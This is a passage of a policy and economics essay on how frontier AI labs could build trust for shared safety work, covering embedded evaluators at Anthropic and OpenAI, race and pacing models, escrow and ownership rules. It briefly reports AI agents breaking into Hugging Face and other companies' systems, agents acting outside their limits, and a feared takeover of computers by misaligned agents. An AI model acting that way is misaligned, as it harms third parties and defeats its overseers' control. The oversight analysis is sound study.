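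This would favour starting a standards body with two or three labs and admitting others later, which is roughly what SAFA's planners have in mind. But the founders' history gives newcomers more reason to trust them only if newcomers can see whether the founders kept their promises. The founders of a shared facility could publish who paid what and when, even if they kept the test results private.

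Two other experiments, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson's *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (2008) and Kartal, Müller and Tremewan's *Building Trust* (2021), used repeated trust games, in which one player puts money at risk and another can either reward that trust or keep the money. A lab that shares a secret or opens its systems first is closer to this situation than to a joint fund, because only one side is exposed. Kartal and colleagues add uncertainty about whether the other player is trustworthy, and they weigh both the costs and the benefits of a gradual approach. The 4 percent threshold in the example above illustrates one such cost. A player who would have trusted her partner fully from the start may choose a small first step simply because it is available, and both then earn less for a while.

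We can't tell from these experiments how large a lab's first payment should be. The players were mostly students who decided for themselves, played for small sums and finished within a session. The experimenters told them the payoffs and, in most versions, what the others had done. Andreoni and Samuelson also set the stakes in their games, as did Ye and colleagues, whereas labs would have to negotiate them. A company's decision passes through executives, lawyers and engineers, and the person who made a promise may have left by the time the next stage is due.

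Labs have some advantages that the anonymous students in the experiments lacked. They know who their partners are, expect to deal with them for years, and can write contracts. Many of the students cooperated even without these advantages. The experiments are most useful as evidence about how large each step should be. A series of moderate steps seems to work better than a token step followed by a very large one. This finding still calls for some caution, because Duffy and colleagues' results suggest that extra rounds can raise contributions without building trust.

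### What can a partner see?

Every version of the advice to start small depends on labs being able to tell whether a partner did its part. Payments are easy to verify. If a lab promised $10 million, its partners can check with the bank the same day whether it transferred the money.

Honest disclosure is much harder to verify, which is the weakness of the FMF's information-sharing agreement. Suppose an honest lab has a serious incident in one quarter out of five, on average, and always reports it. A dishonest lab has just as many incidents but reports none. Lab A initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its partner is dishonest. After a year without reports, A should raise that estimate to 51 percent, even though an honest lab has a 41 percent chance of going a year with nothing to report. A staged exchange of incident reports could therefore damage trust between two honest labs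 that have been lucky enough to avoid incidents.

An evaluator inside the partner's offices would help. If the evaluator would catch three-quarters of hidden incidents and finds none, A's suspicion after a silent year rises only to 35 percent. With a perfect evaluator it stays at 30 percent rather than falling, because even a dishonest lab has nothing to hide in a year without incidents. A learns more about its partner when something goes wrong and the partner reports it before anyone else finds out. The evaluator's main benefit may be that a lab has less reason to hide incidents if it expects to be caught.

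What the evaluator sees also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. A lab may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

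Access is also of limited use without enough time. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from another organisation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

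### Amodei's offer

In September 2026 one lab made a first move in public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei is the head of Anthropic, and he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its models and the way it trains them.
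2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. He wrote that the steps didn't have to come strictly in order. But it makes sense to begin with evaluators because they make later promises easier to check. Two labs that agree to slow down can't see each other's training runs from outside. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as expecting voluntary standard-setting between companies to go better with permanent evaluators in place.

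The first step also passes the test of being riskier for a lab with something to hide. Desks and laptops for a few evaluators cost a company like Anthropic almost nothing. The main risk is what the evaluators may find and publish, which is a small risk for a lab that has told the truth about its practices but could be a very large one for a lab that hasn't. However, an honest lab also risks a leak of trade secrets, so a rival's reluctance to match the offer wouldn't prove that it was dishonest.

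The offer differs from Schelling's scheme in that Anthropic didn't make its promise conditional on anyone else's, so it can't pressure a rival by threatening to withhold its next contribution. It still has some leverage over the second step because it can refuse to limit its own progress until others have let evaluators in.

Sam Altman replied within hours. He called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

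### What Anthropic did

Anthropic took about five weeks to begin. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-member team has company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

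METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then disclose what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

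Anthropic had kept its promise with METR, but METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

It is too early to judge the arrangement by what METR has published. A METR report released on 5 November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the work behind the report had begun well before the new commitment and was separate from it, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help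 other labs speed up. Rivals reading a redacted report must still rely on trust, though trusting METR's judgement is an improvement on trusting Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI did

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One of the principles would give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, about nine weeks after the pledge, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

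The terms of these arrangements differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. The table compares these two pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

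| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Whom they can question | Employees generally, with the company's encouragement | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
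| What the company can ask them to leave out | Customer data, privileged material, some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information, while the agreement rules out all results on internal-only models |

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI itself called the scope less expansive than what METR had proposed in October. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

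### Was OpenAI's match a real second move?

By early December 2026 OpenAI had not matched Anthropic's offer in full. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

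The restrictions weaken the pilots as a test of good faith. If a lab chooses the models, the period and the people, it can steer an evaluator away from its worst problem. A dishonest lab can then accept inspection almost as easily as an honest one, so a partner learns very little from this first step. OpenAI may have good reasons for its limits, since it has unreleased models and trade secrets to protect, but its rivals can't easily tell those reasons from an excuse.

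Some of the terms limit this problem. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined, so a refusal would be visible even if the evidence behind it stayed secret. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

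OpenAI is also giving up information that it can't take back. Transluce's staff will read the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. This goes well beyond the access that OpenAI gave Anthropic in their 2025 cross-testing.

It is less clear that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Altman's pledge clearly was a response, but the programme that followed had other causes. OpenAI was under pressure after the Hugging Face incident and had signed the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and reads this as a retreat from it, although he hopes the pilots will lead to something broader. If OpenAI would have let assessors in anyway, Anthropic has learned little about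 whether its rival reciprocates.

OpenAI promised a large step but has started with a smaller one, which is reasonable if the larger one follows. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. That assessment will be a better test than the pilot. If OpenAI lets Transluce choose which models to examine and which employees to question, it will have accepted a risk that a lab with something to hide would want to avoid. If the second assessment has the same limits as the first, Anthropic should treat Altman's pledge as unfulfilled when deciding whether to rely on OpenAI for the second of Amodei's steps.

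METR already works inside Anthropic and is due to work inside OpenAI. Each lab could let it publish, in the same format, what it asked to see and what it was refused. These reports would reveal no trade secrets, and each lab could use them to compare the other's openness with its own before taking a larger step.

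## What does going slowly cost when the technology moves fast?

While labs stop to check that their partners have paid, the models they want to test keep improving. A staged commitment can therefore protect every lab that joins and still deliver its tests too late. Labs can reduce this risk by building the shared facility faster or by developing their models more slowly. But building faster means committing earlier, when labs know less about what they need.

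### How a race lowers δ

In the earlier example of a testing system that costs Lab A 60 and is worth 100 to Lab B, B pays for each tranche only if δ is above 0.6. A race can push δ below that in several ways. Suppose that in any three months there is a 5 percent chance that one lab pulls so far ahead that it no longer needs the other, a 5 percent chance that one changes its strategy, and a 3 percent chance that someone buys one of them, as SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. The probability that the cooperation survives three months is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.875, and the probability that it survives a year is only about 0.59.

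Whether staging works in such a race depends on how often the labs can complete a stage. The table shows the tranche rule applied to these odds, without accounting for impatience.

| Time between stages | δ | Largest first tranche | Stages needed to build 90% | Time from the first of these stages to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.96 | 22 | 5 | 4 months |
| Three months | 0.88 | 19 | 7 | 18 months |
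| Six months | 0.77 | 13 | 10 | 4.5 years |
| One year | 0.59 | none | none | never |

Labs in a fast race should therefore prefer frequent stages, as long as A can build that quickly and B can check the work within days. A company that approves spending once a year would have to delegate the decision or set the money aside in advance.

The facility can also go out of date while the labs are paying for it. Suppose A agrees in January to build a particular set of tests, and by June every new model passes them. B then has little reason to pay for the rest. Ageing lowers the benefit ratio v of the later tranches and doesn't change δ, but it weakens B's reason to pay just as a lower δ would. B values each dollar of A's work at $1.67. Once ageing cuts that value by 40 percent, to about $1, B gains nothing by continuing, however patient it is.

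### From July 2026 to early 2027

Hassabis proposed his standards body in July 2026, and SAFA's planners hoped to launch theirs by the end of the year or early in 2027. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute had reached a similar figure in May. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months:

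- From July to January is six months, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8.
- From July to March is eight months, and 2² is 4.
- If a voluntary first stage then lasted another year, the total would be 20 months, and 2⁵ is 32.

So if the planners had designed a test in July around tasks that take a person eight hours, models would be able to do 32-hour tasks by March. This is an extrapolation, and METR warned in May that its tests no longer reliably measured tasks above 16 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, task length would grow by a factor of 2.2 from July to March instead of 4. But the pace could also increase. METR's researchers believe that AI assistance accounts for much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

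The danger may grow on a similar timetable. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers. The earlier end of that range is March 2027. By then, a body launched early that year would have had only weeks to hire staff and test anything.

Secure buildings, trained staff and agreements about access stay useful much longer than test questions do. Labs could commit to the buildings, staff and agreements early and choose the tests shortly before they need them.

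Delay also costs labs revenue. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a lab earns back much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. If that period lasts four months and a lab has to hold back a finished model for 30 days of testing, it loses about a quarter of the period. It would lose much less if testers could start while the lab was still preparing the launch.

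### When would two firms slow down by themselves?

Labs would have less need to rush the facility if they developed their models more slowly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its accumulated progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. Disaster can't strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits,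 whichever firm caused it. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above it until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β). Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth but exposes both to a hazard, which we assume for simplicity is a constant λ above the threshold. When λ is smaller than the added growth, both firms would rather race.

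Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing. The firm avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but gives up (1 − g)α in growth. The rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not it slows down, so β doesn't affect the choice. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even though its rival never will.

These two limits divide the model into three regions. If the hazard isn't constant, λ is replaced by the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth the same to a firm as it is under the actual hazard. The third column uses the values α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 from one of the paper's examples.

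| Region | Condition on the effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is stable, and lasting joint pacing is not | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
| Racing and pacing are both stable | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing is stable, and constant racing is not | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

The example's effective hazard of 0.9 puts it in the middle region. For every dollar per period that a firm earns now, joint pacing from the threshold is worth 0.40 and joint racing is worth 0.345, so both firms prefer joint pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. The situation resembles a stag hunt, and neither firm can reach the better outcome by slowing down first if its rival is determined to race.

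Pacing also has to start early enough. If the firms are already too far above the threshold, they keep racing even when none is ahead, because waiting for safety would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed in the meantime. So if a safety institution takes too long to set up, its members may no longer want to slow down by the time it is ready.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 and a shared facility raises g from 0.5 to 0.6. The upper limit falls from 1 to 0.8, and constant racing stops being stable. This is a strong argument for building the facility early, but the model doesn't cover who would pay for it. In the model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so free riding on safety work never arises. The effect is also weaker if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, because faster safety progress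 then makes racing less dangerous too. In that case, racing stays stable at some levels of risk however fast safety advances.

Patience helps if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst dangers of a race then come later and an impatient firm gives them little weight. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the limits. Each firm could also threaten to race forever if the other ever broke an agreement to pace, but this doesn't prevent a race when risk is low and both firms discount the future heavily enough.

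Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they deploy a model. A firm can build a lead before its rival notices, so pacing in the middle region can last only if the delay before deployment is short enough. With the example's other values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay under their formula is about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is only 0.09. If a unit were a year, these would be about seven months and one month. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but they suggest that firms with a weak reason to pace can tolerate very little secrecy. They note that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay.

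Several of the model's assumptions affect how well it applies to real labs. The model has only two firms, with identical profit formulas, and no newcomer can overtake them while they wait. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real labs disagree about how dangerous their models are. The firms also ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about it.

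### Signing before anyone knows who will win

A lab that expects to win has less reason to share the gains, which is an argument for agreeing on terms early, while any lab might still lose. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study such an agreement, in which firms promise to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed the clause in 2020, mainly for fairness. Bova and colleagues ask whether it would also make firms more careful.

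The analysis starts from an earlier race model in which safety slows a firm down. Each firm chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus that level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If a loser gets half as much as the winner when there is no disaster, a leader that knows the size of its lead chooses a safety level of twice that lead, up to 1. A leader ahead by 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

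The clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, so the leader can be more careful. Suppose firms promise the whole prize to good causes and value each dollar given at 60 cents. Every firm then chooses full safety and gets 0.60, whether it wins or loses. In the paper's standard case of two firms, before either knows who is ahead, each expects about 0.58 without the clause, so both would sign.

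Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn where they stand. A leader with a lead of 0.2 expects 0.60 with the clause and only 0.40 without it, so it prefers to keep the clause. It would still like to weaken it, because giving away 71 percent of the prize would be enough for full safety and would leave it with 0.71.

A leader whose lead is above 0.3, however, would be better off without the clause, because it would choose a safety level above 0.6 anyway. By the model's formulas, this happens 72 percent of the time in the standard case, where capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 2. In 56 percent of cases, the leader's withdrawal wouldn't raise the risk, because it is so far ahead that it would choose full safety without any clause. In the other 16 percent, its withdrawal would make disaster more likely. The finding holds much better in a close and crowded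 race. With five firms and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the leader would want to leave only about 1 percent of the time.

Waiting can make a clause easier to negotiate, because firms that know each other's capabilities can choose the smallest donation that ensures full safety. Bova and colleagues nevertheless advise against waiting, because negotiation takes time and safety research may need to start early. They also suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, which makes it a conditional pledge.

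Labs could use a similar promise to fund shared infrastructure. For example, each could pledge 2 percent of any annual profit above $50 billion to a joint testing body. Signing the pledge would cost nothing, and the most profitable lab would pay the most. But the pledge wouldn't fund a facility in 2027, so the labs would still need some cash at the start.

### What labs learn by waiting

Suppose a facility costs 90, and is worth 150 if the labs choose the right design and 30 if they choose the wrong one. If they are 80 percent sure of their design, building at once gains them 36 on average (0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 30 − 90). They could instead spend 10 on a pilot that shows them which design is right, and then build that one for a gain of 60, or 50 after subtracting the cost of the pilot.

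With the odds of survival used earlier, a three-month pilot raises the average gain to 42.5 (0.875 × 60 − 10). A six-month pilot gives about 36, no better than building at once. If the labs are only 50 percent sure of their design, building at once gains them nothing on average, and even the six-month pilot is clearly worthwhile. Labs should therefore build quickly where they already know what they need, as with a secure channel for reporting incidents, and run pilots where they don't, as with tests for whether a model is hiding its intentions.

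A large shared system can also spread one mistake to every lab. Suppose three labs use separate tests, each with a 10 percent chance of missing a danger that all their models share. If the tests fail independently and the labs warn each other, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If they all rely on one test of the same quality, the chance is 10 percent. The real difference is likely to be smaller, because a well-funded shared test would probably be better than any of the three and separate tests often have the same blind spots. Labs still have reason to keep some tests of their own.

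Testing can itself do damage. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems during tests run with the evaluation firm Irregular. Whatever caused each incident, a weakness in the methods of a firm that serves several labs can affect all of them, and a weakness in a shared facility's methods could affect every frontier lab. The labs could limit the damage by starting with a few models on isolated computers and admitting more only after those tests had run safely.

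### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave itself more time by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers had to slow down enough to steer safely.

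The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI had followed incidents in which the companies' agents acted outside their limits.

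Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase about half its lead. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a rival that kept going would increase it by about 27 percent in those six weeks. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and in September Amodei had hoped for an "extra year or two".

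Anthropic has also reassigned staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are being moved. The company's smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time. WPXI reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

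Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, among the risk factors in its stock market listing documents. The blog accepts that something really was delayed, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. A second promise in the essay is equally hard to verify. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into more capable models, though it may use it for safety work.

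The risk of a longer delay depends partly on how far American labs are ahead of China. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in a review of Amodei's essay, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. If Mowshowitz is right, American labs could slow down more than they have and still stay ahead.

Anthropic didn't make the delay conditional on anything its rivals do, so it isn't a tranche in a joint investment. If rivals speed up, Anthropic can't get the six weeks back. Rivals would benefit if Anthropic's next model were less likely to cause a disaster, but their own security won't improve unless Anthropic shares what it learns. If several labs had delayed together for the same six weeks, each would have kept its competitive position, and they could have used the time to set up common tests.

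OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, UA.News reports. It did not match the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this wouldn't show that a rival had rejected pacing, because even in the cooperative outcome the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and only then slows down. If Anthropic is ahead, it will become clear whether its rivals are willing to pace when their models catch up.

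## Which contracts, ownership rules and laws can do the work of staging?

Staging limits what a lab can lose before its partners act, but it takes time. A contract or an ownership rule can sometimes give the same protection and let labs commit larger sums sooner. How well either works depends largely on what a court could check. Economists call a fact *verifiable* if a court can establish it, and *observable* if the partners can see it but couldn't prove it. The date of a payment is verifiable, but much safety work is observable at best.

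### Conditional pledges

A pledge that binds only if every lab signs removes both the fear of paying alone and the temptation to free ride. Suppose a facility costs 120 and is worth 40 to each of five labs, and each lab pledges 24. A lab that signs can't end up paying for a half-funded building, because no lab pays unless all five sign. If the other four have signed, the fifth gains 16 by signing and nothing by refusing, because the facility won't be built without its signature.

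If only four of the five labs had to sign, the fifth could stay out and gain 40 instead of 16. The other four would still go ahead, because each would gain 10 after paying 30. Requiring all five signatures prevents this but lets any one lab block the project or demand a discount for signing. If one lab has no use for the facility, the other four should require only four signatures.

A conditional pledge gets labs to start together, but it can't make them do the work well. It works for money because a court can enforce a promise to pay. It works much less well for a promise to test thoroughly.

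### Money held in escrow

In the earlier example, Lab A can build a testing system for 60 that is worth 100 to Lab B. B could put 80 in escrow with a bank, which would pay A 20 each time A finished one of four parts that cost A 15 each. B could no longer save money by refusing to pay, so the tranches wouldn't have to shrink, and the labs could agree on a last tranche without the plan unravelling. B would get back the money for any part that A never finished.

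But someone has to decide whether a part is finished. If B decides and gets its money back when it rejects the work, it can reject the work and use it anyway. If A decides, it can deliver something worthless and approve it. The labs could agree to send disputed money to a charity, but B could still offer to approve the work if A secretly handed back 10 of the 20. A has already spent 15 and would rather keep 10 than nothing, so B can still hold it up.

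An outside evaluator could replace the judgement with a count. For example, it could prepare ten models with hidden flaws, and the bank would pay if A's system caught at least eight. If a good system catches each flaw 90 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent, the good system passes about 93 percent of the time and the poor one about 5 percent. A court can check this score. However, A then has a reason to build a system that catches the flaws it expects the evaluator to plant, and the most important dangers may be ones nobody thought to plant.

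Escrow also ties up money. If B's deposit sits in the bank for a year on average and B could have earned 10 percent on it elsewhere, B loses 8, which is a fifth of the labs' joint gain of 40.

### An option to buy the other lab out

In *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998) study two partners who invest one after the other. One partner owns the project at first, and the other has an option to buy it later at a price fixed at the start. Nöldeke and Schmidt show that this arrangement can give both partners a reason to invest the right amount.

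Suppose Lab A can build a thorough testing system for 60 or a quick one for 30, and either is worth 40 to A. Lab B can then spend 20 adding its own tests. After that cost, owning the thorough system is worth 120 to B, and owning the quick one 70.

Without an option, the labs bargain after A has built the system. If they split the gain equally, A sells the thorough system for 80 and the quick one for 55. A's profit is then 20 on the thorough system and 25 on the quick one. A therefore builds the quick one, although the thorough one would have produced a larger joint gain (60 against 40).

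Now suppose B has an option to buy at 95. B will use the option if A builds the thorough system, because B then gains 25, but not if A builds the quick one. A earns 35 by building the thorough system and still only 25 by building the quick one. Once B owns the system, it also keeps the whole benefit of the tests it adds. A court would only have to judge whether B gave notice and paid on time, not the quality of A's work.

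However, B could let the option expire and then bargain the price of the thorough system down to 80. If A expects this, it will go back to building the quick version. To deter B from waiting, the labs could give a third lab, C, the right to buy the system at 95 as soon as B's option expires.

An option also works only if the buyer can judge the system's quality for itself, even if it can't prove that quality to others. If A hid a flaw that B can't find, B would pay 95 for a poor system. When several labs depend on the facility, selling it to B gives one competitor control over the tests the others use.

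### Joint ownership and exclusivity

*To trade, or not to trade, that is the question* (Che and Sákovics, 2019) models two partners who bargain while one of them can still invest. In each round, the investor can invest if it hasn't already, and then a randomly chosen partner proposes how to divide the value. If the other refuses, the talks either break down, with a fixed probability, or go to another round. The contract matters because it determines what each partner has if the talks break down.

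Their main finding is that when talks are likely to continue, a worse outcome if they break down can encourage investment. Suppose A can spend 60 to raise the value of a joint system from 50 to 140. Each lab owns half of the system and could get 15 from its half alone. If A invests and the labs equally split the gain from cooperating, A gets 70 and keeps 10 after the cost of investing. A would get 15 by walking away without investing, so it does that instead.

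If the labs own everything jointly and neither can use any part without the other's consent, A again gets 70 and keeps 10. Walking away is now worth nothing, so A invests. Earlier theorists advised against joint ownership of assets that are useful only together, because each owner can block the other. Here that power helps, because it gives both labs a reason to stay in the deal.

The result depends on the talks being likely to continue after a failed round. If A hasn't invested yet, B expects it to invest in the next round and won't offer much for the unimproved system. If there were only one round, A would do better to skip the investment and take half of the 50. In this example, A invests only if the talks have at least a 50 percent chance of continuing after each failed round.

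An exclusivity agreement can have the same effect. Suppose that if negotiations broke down, A would get nothing but B could get 30 by using another supplier. A's share after investing would be 55, less than its cost of 60. If B promises to use only A's tests, A's share rises to 70, which covers the cost.

With either remedy, good safety tests may sit unused if the labs fall out, while the models they were meant for go on sale. A deposit would be better. In the joint-ownership example, each lab could keep its half and deposit a little over 5, which would go to a charity if the talks broke down. That would discourage walking away just enough for A to invest, and both labs could still use their tests after a quarrel.

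Che and Sákovics assume that no court can verify the investment, which is a reasonable assumption for safety work. But the partners must still be able to observe it. If B can't tell whether A has improved the system, B has no reason to pay more for it.

### A neutral owner, and the sale of Hugging Face

A foundation that no lab controls could own the facility instead. It would have no model of its own to favour, and it could keep each lab's secrets from the others. Labs would still have to prevent free riding, perhaps with conditional pledges. And neutrality doesn't ensure good work, because a foundation that depends on the labs' fees may be reluctant to fail their models.

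A neutral owner can also stop being neutral. In 2023 Google, Amazon, AMD, Nvidia and other competing technology companies each bought a small stake in Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the whole company, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers and trains its own models.

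Nvidia may well keep its promise, since a closed platform would be worth less to it. But people who had built their work around Hugging Face had no vote on the sale, and small stakes didn't give the other technology companies control either. A shared safety facility would hold much more sensitive material, including unreleased models and reports of failures. Its charter could:

- forbid a sale to any company that trains frontier models or supplies the chips for them,
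- require the consent of three-quarters of the members for any other sale,
- give members the right to copy the tests and delete their own confidential data before control changes,
- require every member's consent to change these rules.

A court could readily enforce such rules, because a change of ownership is much easier to prove than a decline in the quality of testing. But they would not stop a would-be buyer from hiring the facility's staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The facility could put notice periods in its employment contracts, but it couldn't make its experts stay.

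### Voluntary promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can refuse a safety agreement but face a penalty for breaking one. Pairs of developers, each following one of five strategies, race for a prize. Each developer works either safely or unsafely throughout the race, and safe work is slower. The agreement is a conditional pledge because it takes effect only if both developers sign.

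| Strategy | Signs? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Works safely if the partner also signs, unsafely otherwise, and never punishes |
| Enforcer | Yes | Does the same, but punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely anyway |
| Safe outsider | No | Always works safely |
| Open racer | No | Always works unsafely, without having promised anything |

Developers tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the main example, the prize is worth 100 for each round the race would take at the safe speed, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe winner avoids disaster with probability p. Ignoring some small costs and income, two safe developers get 50 each per round, and two unsafe ones expect 75p each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 150p, and the safe one gets nothing.

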